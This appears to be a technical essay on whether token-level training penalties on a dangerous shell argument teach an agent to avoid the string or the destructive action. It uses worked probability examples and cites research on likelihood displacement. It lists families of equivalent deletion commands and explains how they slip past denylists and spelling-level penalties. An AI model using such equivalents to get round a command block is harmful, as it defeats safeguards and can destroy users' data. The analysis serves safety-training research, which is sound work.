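# Token-level penalties on dangerous command arguments: aversion to a string or avoidance of the action

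## How a penalty is placed on a command argument, and what counts as the same command

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, a separate program runs it, and the output goes into the model's context before the model writes the next command. Agents often use the shell, the text interface of Linux and similar systems, where a short command can list a folder's contents or delete the folder. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, a developer can train against the mistake with a *token-level penalty*, a training loss that lowers the probability of chosen tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) at chosen positions. The obvious choice is to penalize the few tokens that made the command dangerous.

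A shell offers many ways to do nearly everything. A command's *spelling*, or surface form, is its exact string, and its *effect* is what it changes in the world. The loss depends on the spelling, but the developer cares about the effect. After training, the model may have stopped erasing the folder, or it may have stopped writing only the penalised line and still erase the folder with others. No published study appears to have penalised one spelling of a shell argument and then counted how often the model used equivalent ones, so any answer must rely on indirect evidence.

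### What the model writes when it calls a tool

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything so far, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole call $y$ in a context $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the call before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's trainable parameters.

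Most of those tokens only mark the structure of the call. In the format of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, control tokens separate the model's reasoning, the header that names the tool, and the body that holds the arguments. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that when the model drops or fuses one of these tokens, the parser sometimes finds no argument and the call goes out empty. Sometimes a stray marker ends up inside the tool's name, and the surrounding software rejects the call because no tool has that name.

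Suppose an agent is working in the folder `/home/ana/shop`, and the user has asked it to clear out old build files. The right argument is `{"command": "rm -r build"}`. The agent writes `{"command": "rm -r data"}` instead, and the customer records are gone. (The program `rm` removes files. By default it leaves directories alone, according to Arch Linux's *RM(1)*, the manual page for the program; the option `-r` makes it remove them with everything inside.)

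Nearly every token of the bad call also appears in the good one, so a developer who penalises all of them is also training against the braces, the quotation marks, the tool's name and the useful `rm -r`. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model away from flawed reasoning, warns that this kind of indiscriminate penalty also falls on ordinary grammatical tokens. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds, more specifically, that penalising certain tokens of wrong answers lowers the likelihood of correct answers. It scores each token for this side effect and reduces the penalty on the tokens where it is largest. *GAW-PO* (2026) similarly gives every token of a rejected answer a weight between 0 and 1.

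### Marking the penalised span

A blunter solution is to penalise only the offending part of a bad action. The tokens that receive the penalty are called the *penalised span*. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, find this span with a mechanical rule that compares a good and a bad next turn for the same conversation. The span starts at the first token where the bad turn differs from the good one and ends just before the longest ending that the two turns share. The span therefore excludes closing tags and the end-of-turn marker, which the good turn also needs. The one exception is a turn that stops too early, where the premature end-of-turn marker is the mistake.

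Their tools manage things like calendars and mailboxes, but the rule works just as well on a shell command. For the bad call `rm -r data` it gives these spans, assuming that tokens break at spaces (which real tokenizers only roughly do):

| Good turn at the same point | Penalised span of the bad call |
|---|---|
| `rm -r build` | `data` |
| `ls data` (list the folder's contents) | `rm -r` |
| A question asking the user to confirm | The whole call, up to the end-of-turn marker |

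The bad command is identical in all three rows, but the first pairing trains against a folder name, the second against a program and its flag, and the third against making the call before asking. What counts as "the dangerous argument" therefore depends partly on which good example the developer happened to write. Developers who expect the model to learn the intended lesson should probably look at the spans first.

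### Three losses

*Unlikelihood loss* is the simplest of the penalties. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves. A token with probability $p$ costs $-\log(1-p)$. Kovalenko and Redchych average this over the penalised span $S$ of a bad call $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})\bigr)$$

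where $|S|$ is the number of tokens in the span. At $p=0.3$ a token costs 0.36, and at $p=0.001$ it costs 0.001. A little calculus shows that the downward push on the token's raw score, before the model turns scores into probabilities, is exactly $p$. The pressure fades as the token becomes rare.

When a span has several tokens, this can put most of the penalty on a token that the earlier ones almost fully determine. Suppose the tokenizer splits a folder name in two, and the model gives the first half a probability of 0.3 and the second half, once the first is written, a probability of 0.999. The penalty on the second half is 6.9, about nineteen times the penalty on the first, although the first half had already settled which folder the command would name. *Negative Self-Distillation* describes the general problem that the loss grows without bound as a token's probability approaches 1, and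 training can become unstable.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) comes from research on unlearning, where the aim is to make a model forget part of its training data. The older method there was to push the log-probability of the unwanted text down, step after step. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the push never lets up, even on text the model has already forgotten, and that the model soon produces gibberish. Their loss measures the unwanted text against a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$. Applied to a span, it is

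$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\bigl(1+r^{\beta}\bigr),\qquad r=\prod_{t\in S}\frac{p_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})}$$

The ratio $r$ is 1 when training starts and falls as the span becomes rarer. The strength of the push, relative to the older method, is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and goes to 0. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how soon the push weakens. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Kovalenko and Redchych use, it weakens slowly, and its relative strength is still about two thirds when the span has become a thousand times rarer.

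*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on pairs of a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. If you delete the preferred response from this formula, you get NPO, up to a constant factor.

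DPO compares whole responses, so nobody has to mark a span. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that the tokens before the first difference contribute equally to both terms of the loss and cancel. Every token from the first difference onward still counts, including brackets and field names that have no bearing on which call is better. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while the good call becomes less likely, as long as the bad call's probability drops faster.

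DPO may have a different problem with near-identical preference pairs, which are what a single dangerous argument produces. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports that the training signal vanished on pairs of tool calls, some of which differed in only one parameter value. The paper's derivation of this result is loose, because equal log-ratios leave the weighting factor at one half, not zero, so the observation is better supported than the explanation.

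The penalties are rarely used alone. Kovalenko and Redchych add the ordinary loss on the good call at every step, give the unlikelihood or NPO term a weight of 0.3, and use half of the training batches for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good examples.

The unlikelihood and NPO formulas contain only the probability of the penalised spelling, and DPO adds one preferred response. None of them includes the line `rm --recursive data`. Its probability will change only because the same parameters produce it, and whether it rises or falls is a question for theory and experiment.

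### Equivalence by effect

*Equivalent commands* have different spellings and the same effect in a given environment. To find out how likely a model is to cause an effect $E$, one has to add up every spelling that produces it:

$$P(E\mid x,e)=\sum_{s\,:\,g(s,e)\in E}p_\theta(s\mid x)$$

Here $e$ is the environment, $s$ is a spelling, and $g(s,e)$ is the state of the system after $s$ runs in $e$. The effect $E$ is a set of end states, which in the example contains every state in which `/home/ana/shop/data` no longer exists.

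The sum adapts a formula for sentences from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023). In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The model looks uncertain at the token level, but the first two answers mean the same thing, and that meaning has a probability of 0.9.

Holtzman, West and colleagues described this problem earlier in question answering. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), they observed that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same finite probability, so a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one on a multiple-choice test. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a model puts the most total probability on the right concept but its answer is still marked wrong. A developer who checks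 only whether `rm -r data` no longer appears would make the same error by treating the probability of one string as the probability of what it stands for.

No general procedure can determine which spellings belong in the sum just by reading the commands. Bash, the usual Linux shell, is a full programming language, and *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) notes that equivalence between two Bash commands is therefore undecidable. A practical alternative is to run both commands in identical sandboxes and compare the sandboxes afterwards.

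Running two commands and comparing the results works, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that it can count different commands as the same. In a folder that holds only text files, "delete everything" and "delete the text files" both leave an empty folder, but their results differ if the folder also holds other files. Testing in several environments addresses this. The comparison also requires deciding which differences matter. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) give the example of two commands that report a folder's disk usage in different units. The outputs differ, but both answer the request. They run both commands, have a language model compare the outputs, and report that this method determines equivalence with 95% confidence. The choice is easier for a deletion, because the state of the disk matters much more than the printed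 text.

Consequences outside the machine can matter too. Kovalenko and Redchych sort tools by effect into those that only compute, those that read, those whose writes can be corrected, and those whose effects can't be undone. Sending an email goes in the last group because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message.

### The environment decides

What a command does depends on $e$ in the formula. `rm -r data` and `rm -r /home/ana/shop/data` are the same command when the agent's working directory is `/home/ana/shop`. If the agent runs them from `/home/ana` instead, the first either fails or erases a different folder called `data`. A command that needs Python does nothing on a machine without it. If Ana has set up an alias, a custom command name in her shell's configuration, so that `rm` moves files to a trash folder, even the penalised spelling is harmless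 on her machine.

A list of equivalent commands is reliable only for the machine on which it was checked, and even careful people can get the machine's setup wrong. When Westenfelder and colleagues checked a public benchmark of 224 Bash tasks by hand, they found 32 in which the environment was at fault, for instance because it lacked a file, variable or program that a valid command needed. They also fixed a reset script that had let the two supposedly identical sandboxes become different.

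With that proviso, the equivalents of a command fall into a few families:

| Family | What differs from the penalised spelling | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Options split, grouped, reordered or written in long form | The forms that the program accepts |
| Paths | Another name for the same location | The working directory and any links |
| Aliases | A user-defined name for a command | The shell's configuration |
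| Encodings | The same text in another representation, which something decodes before it runs | A decoder on the machine |
| Other tools | A different program with the same effect | The installed software |
| Chains | Several calls that have the effect only together | What persists between calls |

The first family comes from ordinary convention. Florida State University's *POSIX Conventions for Command Line Arguments* treats `-lst`, `-tls` and `-t -l -s` as interchangeable, and the manual page for `rm` lists `-r`, `-R` and `--recursive` as one option. Three everyday ways to delete Ana's folder are `rm -r data`, `rm --recursive /home/ana/shop/data`, and the Python function call `shutil.rmtree("data")`. Any of them could appear in a script whose author wasn't trying to disguise the command.

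The families differ in how many tokens they share with the penalised string. A command with a reordered flag shares nearly all of them, while the Python version shares little beyond the folder's name. Chains are the hardest case for a token-level penalty because each call may be harmless on its own, which leaves no obvious token to penalise, and the sum above has to run over whole sequences of calls.

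### A penalty in training and a block at run time

Many agent products use a different defence, a *denylist*, in which software outside the model compares each command with a list of forbidden patterns and refuses to run a match. Like a training penalty, a denylist targets particular strings, but it leaves $p_\theta(s\mid x)$ unchanged. The model still gives the forbidden command a high probability, and if that command is blocked, the next most likely attempt may well be an equivalent. Welleck and colleagues made a related point about repetitive text. Changing how text is sampled leaves the underlying model unchanged, and the model often still gives higher probability to semantically similar phrasing.

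A training penalty changes the model's token probabilities, and the change applies wherever the model runs, including on machines with no denylist. Whether this improves on a denylist depends on what the model learned. If it learned to avoid only the listed strings, it has the same gaps as a denylist. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 real denylists and seven kinds of file operation. Depending on the kind, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that targeted it missed at least one equivalent command, and these figures are lower bounds. The percentages don't carry over to training, because a network, unlike a list of patterns, can generalise from one spelling to another. But they do suggest that a developer who tries to penalise every spelling by hand will miss many.

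### Two rival outcomes

*String aversion* means that the penalised spelling becomes rare while equivalent spellings stay as likely or become more likely. *Action avoidance* means that all spellings with the harmful effect become rare, including those that never appeared in penalty training.

To tell these apart one needs *held-out spellings*, equivalent commands that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. (The model will have met most of them in its original training data, which is why it can write them at all. They are held out of the penalty stage.) The invented numbers below show what each outcome would look like for Ana's folder:

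| Spelling | Before | String aversion | Action avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r data` (penalised) | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| `rm --recursive /home/ana/shop/data` (held out) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| `shutil.rmtree("data")` (held out) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Total for these three | 0.38 | 0.251 | 0.003 |

The first row is the same under both outcomes, so a test on the penalised spelling can't distinguish them. The total is a better measure but can still mislead. Under string aversion it falls by a third, which might look like progress even though each held-out spelling becomes at least three times as likely.

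Real results could easily fall between string aversion and action avoidance. A model might generalise across flags and paths but not to other tools, in which case the answer depends on which families the tester held out. A model could also make the probability in every row small by no longer deleting anything. It would technically avoid the action but be useless for the job Ana gave it, so the test should also include the probability of `rm -r build`.

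## Theory: where probability goes when one spelling is penalised

The probabilities at one position add up to 1, so other tokens gain whatever the penalised token loses. Whether Ana's folder survives depends on which tokens gain it. We can work out the answer for a single position by hand, and it is discouraging. A real network is harder to predict because the same weights produce every command, so a change made for one spelling also shifts the probabilities of the others.

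### One step at one position

Before it picks a token, the model has a raw score, or *logit*, $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_v=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Call the penalised token $a$. The most basic penalty pushes $\log p_a$ down. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored samples of its own output, makes the same push when a sample scores badly, and there it goes by the name of a negative policy-gradient step. Differentiating the softmax gives

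$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial z_v}=\mathbb{1}(v=a)-p_v$$

where $\mathbb{1}(v=a)$ is 1 for the penalised token and 0 for every other. A step of strength $k$ against this gradient changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_a=-k(1-p_a),\qquad \Delta z_v=+k\,p_v\quad (v\neq a)$$

The penalty lowers the penalised token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to the probability that other token already had. The rises add up to the size of the fall. These expressions contain no term for what a token does when the command runs.

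Unlikelihood loss pushes in the same direction. Welleck and colleagues derived its gradient, which amounts to the step above with $k=\eta\,p_a/(1-p_a)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analyse a variant that lowers the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which gives $k=\eta\,p_a$. NPO has its own weight, which depends on how far the token has fallen since training began. The losses therefore differ only in how hard they push at a given moment:

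| Loss | $k/\eta$ at $p_a=0.60$ | at 0.01 | at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability (policy gradient) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO with $\beta=0.1$, starting from 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Probability itself | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

### A worked example

Suppose Ana's agent has just written `rm`. The numbers in the table are invented, and each continuation is treated as a single token. The option `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts, and `-i` makes `rm` ask before each removal. The commands in the first three rows all delete a folder and everything in it. The developer penalises `-rf`.

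| Continuation | Before | `-rf` removed, the rest rescaled | After one step with $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-rf` | 0.60 | 0 | 0.34 |
| `-r` | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| `-fr` | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| `-i` | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| Stop and ask | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| **Recursive deletion** | **0.85** | **0.625** | **0.78** |

The third column shows what a perfect filter on the string `-rf` would do. The model would never write that string again, but it would still delete recursively more than half the time.

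The last column is calculated from the formula. The logit of `-rf` falls by $2\times0.40=0.8$, while `-r` gains 0.4, asking gains 0.2, and the two rare options gain 0.1 each. After the softmax, the penalised spelling loses over 40% of its probability, but the probability of `-r` nearly doubles, and the total for recursive deletion falls only from 0.85 to about 0.78. The probability of asking also rises by half, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence that the model has learned to avoid the action.

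The penalty moves probability only among the options available at this position. `rm --recursive` also branches off here, so it would gain probability. A Python script that calls `shutil.rmtree("data")` diverges from `rm` earlier, at the token where the model picks a program, so in this theory its probability doesn't change. Both results fit the definition of string aversion.

### Stronger penalties favour the likeliest substitute

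The obvious response is to penalise harder. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, prove a proposition about what happens then. Leave out the penalised token and rescale the others so that they add up to 1. If token $v$ starts with the share $\nu_v$, then after a step of strength $k$ its share is

$$\nu_v^{(k)}=\frac{\nu_v\,e^{k p_v}}{\sum_{u\neq a}\nu_u\,e^{k p_u}}$$

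The exponential factor is largest for the tokens that were already likely, so a larger $k$ tilts the shares further towards them, unless all the alternatives start out equally likely, in which case their shares stay equal. As $k$ grows, the penalised token always becomes rarer. The entropy of the remaining shares (a measure of how evenly they are spread) never increases, and their distance from the original shares never decreases.

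In the worked example, `-r` starts with 50% of the unpenalised probability and has 56% of it after the step with $k=2$. The share for asking falls from 25% to 23%, even though its probability rises. A single step with $k=10$ nearly eliminates `-rf`, reducing its probability to 0.006, but leaves the probability of recursive deletion at 0.82, higher than after the step with $k=2$. With $k=20$, the probability of recursive deletion is 0.93, higher than before the penalty.

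Nobody trains with steps that large, and the proposition covers only one step. But small steps build up in much the same way, because each gain for `-r` entitles it to a bigger share of the next one. Starting from the same invented numbers and taking many tiny steps gives this path:

| `-rf` | `-r` | Stop and ask | Recursive deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
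| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

The four losses all push the probabilities in the same direction, so if nothing else is training the model, they all follow this path, though at different speeds. Recursive deletion is least likely when the probability of `-rf` has fallen to about 0.19. Once it drops below roughly 0.02, recursive deletion is more likely than it was at the start, and soon afterwards asking becomes less likely than it was at the start. A developer tracking only `-rf` would see steady improvement, because its probability falls throughout.

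Ren and Sutherland had earlier named this the *squeezing effect*. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent, which is training that raises a loss instead of lowering it. The penalty achieves least when the penalised token is already rare, but it still shifts probability among the other options. Suppose the probability of `-rf` has fallen to 0.001 and the other options have kept their original proportions. A policy-gradient step with $k=2$ can remove almost nothing from `-rf`, yet it raises the probability of recursive deletion from 0.63 to 0.73. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes this problem in DPO training of models that handle both images and text. It traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already unlikely under the model but still produce an outsized gradient.

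Unlikelihood loss mostly avoids this waste. With the same learning rate, its $k$ is about 0.002 when the probability of `-rf` is 0.001, so the probabilities barely change. This is a good reason to prefer a penalty that fades, but it doesn't prevent the damage done while the probability of `-rf` is falling. A developer who keeps training until it reaches 0.001 ends up in the last row of the table with any of these losses.

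Yeo and colleagues shift the penalties in failed answers towards tokens the model was confident about and spare the positions where it was uncertain. With this approach, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 31.0% accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, against 25.4% when the penalties fell mostly on uncertain positions and successful answers were treated the same way. The case for this approach is less clear-cut for commands, because an uncertain position is worth sparing only if some of the alternatives there are good.

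### When redistribution helps

Zhu and colleagues found that training on mistakes alone can work very well. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, updating it only on its wrong answers. With one attempt per problem, its test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that also learns from right answers, reached 76.6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on mistakes solved 96.9% of the problems, the same share as before training, while a model trained only on right answers fell to 91.2%.

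Their explanation is the logit formula above. The penalty moves probability from the wrong step to steps the model already considered likely, without teaching it anything new. In mathematics, the next most likely step is often correct. Training also stops by itself on a problem the model no longer gets wrong.

A penalty on `-rf` has neither advantage. The most likely alternative to `-rf` is `-r`, which deletes the same folder. The program that graded the mathematics checked the final answer, so it penalised a wrong answer however the model worded it, but a penalty on one spelling stops applying once the model no longer uses that spelling.

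Redistribution could still help Ana if the penalty fell on a different token. Suppose the agent has written `rm -r` and the developer penalises `data`. If the next most likely folder is `build`, most of the lost probability goes to the correct command. If it is `./data`, most goes to another spelling of the same mistake, and the customer records are no safer.

Real training recipes usually add a term for the good example, and this changes the picture a lot. Welleck and colleagues give the gradient for the combination. When a good token and a penalised token compete at the same position, and the penalty has weight $\alpha$, the logit of any third token changes by

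$$\Delta z_v=-\eta\,p_v\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}\right)$$

The logits of these bystander tokens rise only if $p_a$ is greater than $1/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.3$, the weight that Kovalenko and Redchych use, the threshold is about 0.77, so the logit of `-r` would fall in the worked example.

When the good token is stopping to ask and the learning rate is 2, one step combining the penalty with the good example cuts the probability of recursive deletion from 0.85 to 0.32. The good example alone cuts it to 0.36, so the penalty adds little here. `-r` is slightly more likely with the penalty than with the good example alone, at 0.15 rather than 0.13. Any experiment that combines the two terms therefore needs a control run without the penalty. The benefit also depends on the good example, since a good turn that reads `rm -r build` would make `-r` more likely.

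Listing more spellings doesn't reliably fix the penalty either. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, show that when unlikelihood loss covers several tokens at one position, some of them can still rise. If the developer in the example penalised all three deleting options separately, the first small step would raise `-r`, because the penalty on `-rf` raises it more than its own penalty lowers it. Jiang and colleagues propose a loss that compares the penalised tokens directly with the good one and leaves every other logit alone.

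DPO has the same property when both responses are single tokens, since $\log p_+-\log p_-=z_+-z_-$ and all the other logits cancel. If each logit had its own parameter, DPO would leave the other tokens' logits unchanged. In a real network the logits share parameters, so a DPO update can change those too.

### What shared weights change

A network computes its logits from weights that it uses for every token in every context. A penalty changes those weights, and so changes everything else that depends on them. To first order in the learning rate, a step on the loss $\mathcal{L}(a)$ changes the log-probability of another spelling $b$ by

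$$\Delta\log\pi(b)\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(b)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(a)$$

Here $\pi(b)$ is the model's probability for $b$, and $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the vector of derivatives with respect to all the weights. The dot product is positive when the weight changes that make $a$ rarer would also make $b$ rarer, so the penalty lowers $\pi(b)$ too. It is near zero when $a$ and $b$ depend on unrelated directions in the weights, and the penalty then barely changes $\pi(b)$. When the dot product is negative, the penalty makes $b$ likelier.

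The two spellings need not share a context. If the penalty is on `rm -r data`, $b$ could be the useful `rm -r build` in the same folder, or `rm -r data` on a machine where `data` is rubbish. The penalty may also spread to these commands.

Ren splits the right-hand side into three factors: how far the model's prediction is from the target set by the loss, how similar the two examples are to the network, and an adjustment that accounts for probabilities having to add up to 1. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing refusals of harmless requests, uses the same decomposition to describe how training on one prompt changes the response to another. It tracks only the first token of the response to keep the calculation manageable.

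The last layer of the network shows how competition and similarity work against each other. The layers below it produce a *hidden vector* $h$ that summarises the context. Each token has an output vector $W_v$, and its logit is $z_v=W_v\cdot h$. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, simplify the mathematics by treating both kinds of vector as directly trainable. Applied to a penalty on one token, that simplification gives

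$$\Delta\log p_b\approx k\left(\|h\|^2\Bigl(p_a+p_b-\sum_u p_u^2\Bigr)-(W_a-\bar W)\cdot(W_b-\bar W)\right)$$

where $\bar W$ is the average output vector, weighted by probability. The first term is the competition from the worked example, in which the likeliest substitutes gain most. The second term lowers $b$ if its output vector differs from the average in the same way as that of $a$. Since `-r` and `-rf` appear in similar places in code and documentation, their vectors may well be alike, which would pull `-r` down along with `-rf`. Whether it pulls hard enough is a matter of measurement.

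Ren's experiments suggest that networks treat rewordings as similar. Ren fine-tuned small models, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 good responses and tracked the probability of other responses to the same prompts. Rephrasings of the trained response became more likely at first, then less likely. Ungrammatical strings became less likely from the start. Ren's explanation is that similarity to the trained response initially raises the probability of the rephrasings, but this effect weakens as the model learns the trained response, and competition for probability then lowers it.

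A penalty pushes probability in the opposite direction from a reward. If the whole pattern reverses too, equivalent commands would become rarer early in penalty training and recover later. In a test run too early, the drop would look like avoidance of the action. This is a conjecture, because these experiments only rewarded responses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured such dot products throughout training. They collected responses from the finished model, then went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether the penalty part of the loss was moving the model towards or away from those responses. The calculation matched the actual effect of a single step almost perfectly.

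When NPO trained Llama 3.2 models with no good examples, the penalty steered them towards their final responses at every checkpoint. The effect was different when training also included good examples. In the reinforcement-learning methods PPO and GRPO, the good examples steered models towards their final responses and the penalties pushed them away, including in a GRPO run on function calls. In DPO, the penalties had no clear steering effect on familiar kinds of prompt, but they did on related unfamiliar ones late in training. So the path in the table of small steps is probably a reasonable guide to the risk of using a penalty alone, but a poor guide to its effect when mixed with good examples.

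### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues call it *likelihood displacement* when DPO's loss improves but the preferred response becomes less likely. They reproduced it with a single training prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Variants of "Yes" had some of the largest increases in probability.

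The output vectors $W$ explain how this can happen. A DPO step changes the log-probability of any third token $z$ in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_{+}-W_{-})$, plus a constant that is the same for every $z$. Subtracting the vectors for "No" and "Never" cancels most of what they share, including the part that means refusal. In this case, the remainder pointed towards "Yes".

For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter too. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score as

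$$\text{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^- -\|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. To test the score, the researchers sorted preference pairs by it and trained on groups of 512. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, was not a useful predictor. How similar two commands look may therefore be a poor guide to how a penalty will spread between them.

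Their most striking result, now mainly of historical interest, came from an attempt to make two 2024 models refuse more unsafe requests. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of the training pairs both the preferred and the rejected response were refusals. DPO training cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary loss on the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusals less.

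These results suggest that a penalty can move a model's behaviour well beyond the penalised words, in a direction that can't be predicted from the meaning of the training pairs alone. The models stopped refusing after training pushed down particular refusals, which could mean that the penalty spread from the wording to the action, in this case the wrong action. But refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which *neither* response was a refusal. If penalties simply spread to whatever the rejected response did, refusals should have risen in that experiment.

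### What near-identical commands can teach

The pessimistic case starts with a good call, `rm -r build`, and a bad one, `rm -r data`. They are identical until the folder name, so the hidden vector just before the name is identical too. Any change that makes `data` less likely in that context lowers the loss. Slightly lowering its score is enough, and the model need not connect the penalty with customer records. The loss has no term for the earlier point where the model could have chosen Python instead of `rm`.

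However, the gradient runs back from the last layer through all the earlier layers that contributed to the token. If the model has an internal feature for "about to delete this folder" that raises the scores of `rm`, `-rf` and `shutil.rmtree` in their respective positions, penalising one of them weakens the feature and makes the others rarer too. A capable model plausibly has features like this, since it has to settle on an effect before it can choose how to bring it about.

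Extending the worked example makes the disagreement more precise. Add one parameter that raises the logits of all three deleting options together, and let $g$ measure how strongly they respond to training it. The step with $k=2$ now lowers each of those logits by an additional $2g(1-0.85)=0.3g$. The numbers are again invented:

| Strength of the shared feature, $g$ | `-r` after the step | Recursive deletion after the step |
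|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shared feature) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

So the two sides can agree that the model represents the effect and still disagree about how much of the change goes into the shared feature and how much into the individual spelling. In the second row, a shared feature exists but barely matters. In the third row, the probability of recursive deletion falls a long way, while the probability of `-r` is still above its original 0.20.

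The factor $1-0.85$ is the probability of not deleting recursively. Once the agent has written `rm`, nearly every continuation deletes the folder, so a penalty there does little to separate deleting from not deleting. If the penalty fell earlier, where the chance of deletion was 0.3, the factor would be 0.7 and the push on the shared feature would be more than four times as strong. This is a reason to choose good examples that differ from the bad call early, such as ones where the agent asks the user before calling any tool, so that the penalised span begins where the model decides whether to delete.

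The possibilities make different predictions about held-out spellings. Suppose the developer has penalised `-rf` in `rm -rf data`:

| What the penalty mainly changes | `rm -r data` | `shutil.rmtree("data")` | `rm -r build` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score of `-rf` after `rm` | Likelier | Unchanged | Likelier |
| A feature for deleting folders | Rarer | Rarer, if Python code uses the same feature | Rarer |
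| A feature for destroying Ana's records | Rarer | Rarer, on the same condition | Little changed |

Only the last row shows what the developer wants. The middle row counts as action avoidance, but the agent has also become worse at clearing out build files. Displacement could produce other patterns, such as more frequent use of a command that nobody tested.

Theory alone isn't enough to tell which row describes a given model, because that depends on dot products between gradients. These vary with the model's size, what it learned before the penalty stage, the context, and the good examples in the mix. A developer could calculate the dot product for each held-out spelling before training, with little compute. Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest this would predict the effect of the next step well. It would be less reliable for a whole training run, because every step changes the gradients.

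## Experiments that forbid words in ordinary text

When someone forbids a word in a text, its meaning can still appear through the same word with a different ending, a synonym or a paraphrase. This is much like string aversion, and it is easy to study because anyone can read the output and see what replaced the word. Most of the researchers who ran these experiments were trying to improve translations or make fiction less clichéd, not to study safety, so a good substitute was often their goal.

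### Czech endings

Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) published an early count of the substitutes in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*. They used small English-to-Czech translation models, now several generations old, and supplied a list of words to keep out of each translation. Czech is a hard test because one word can take many endings depending on its role in the sentence.

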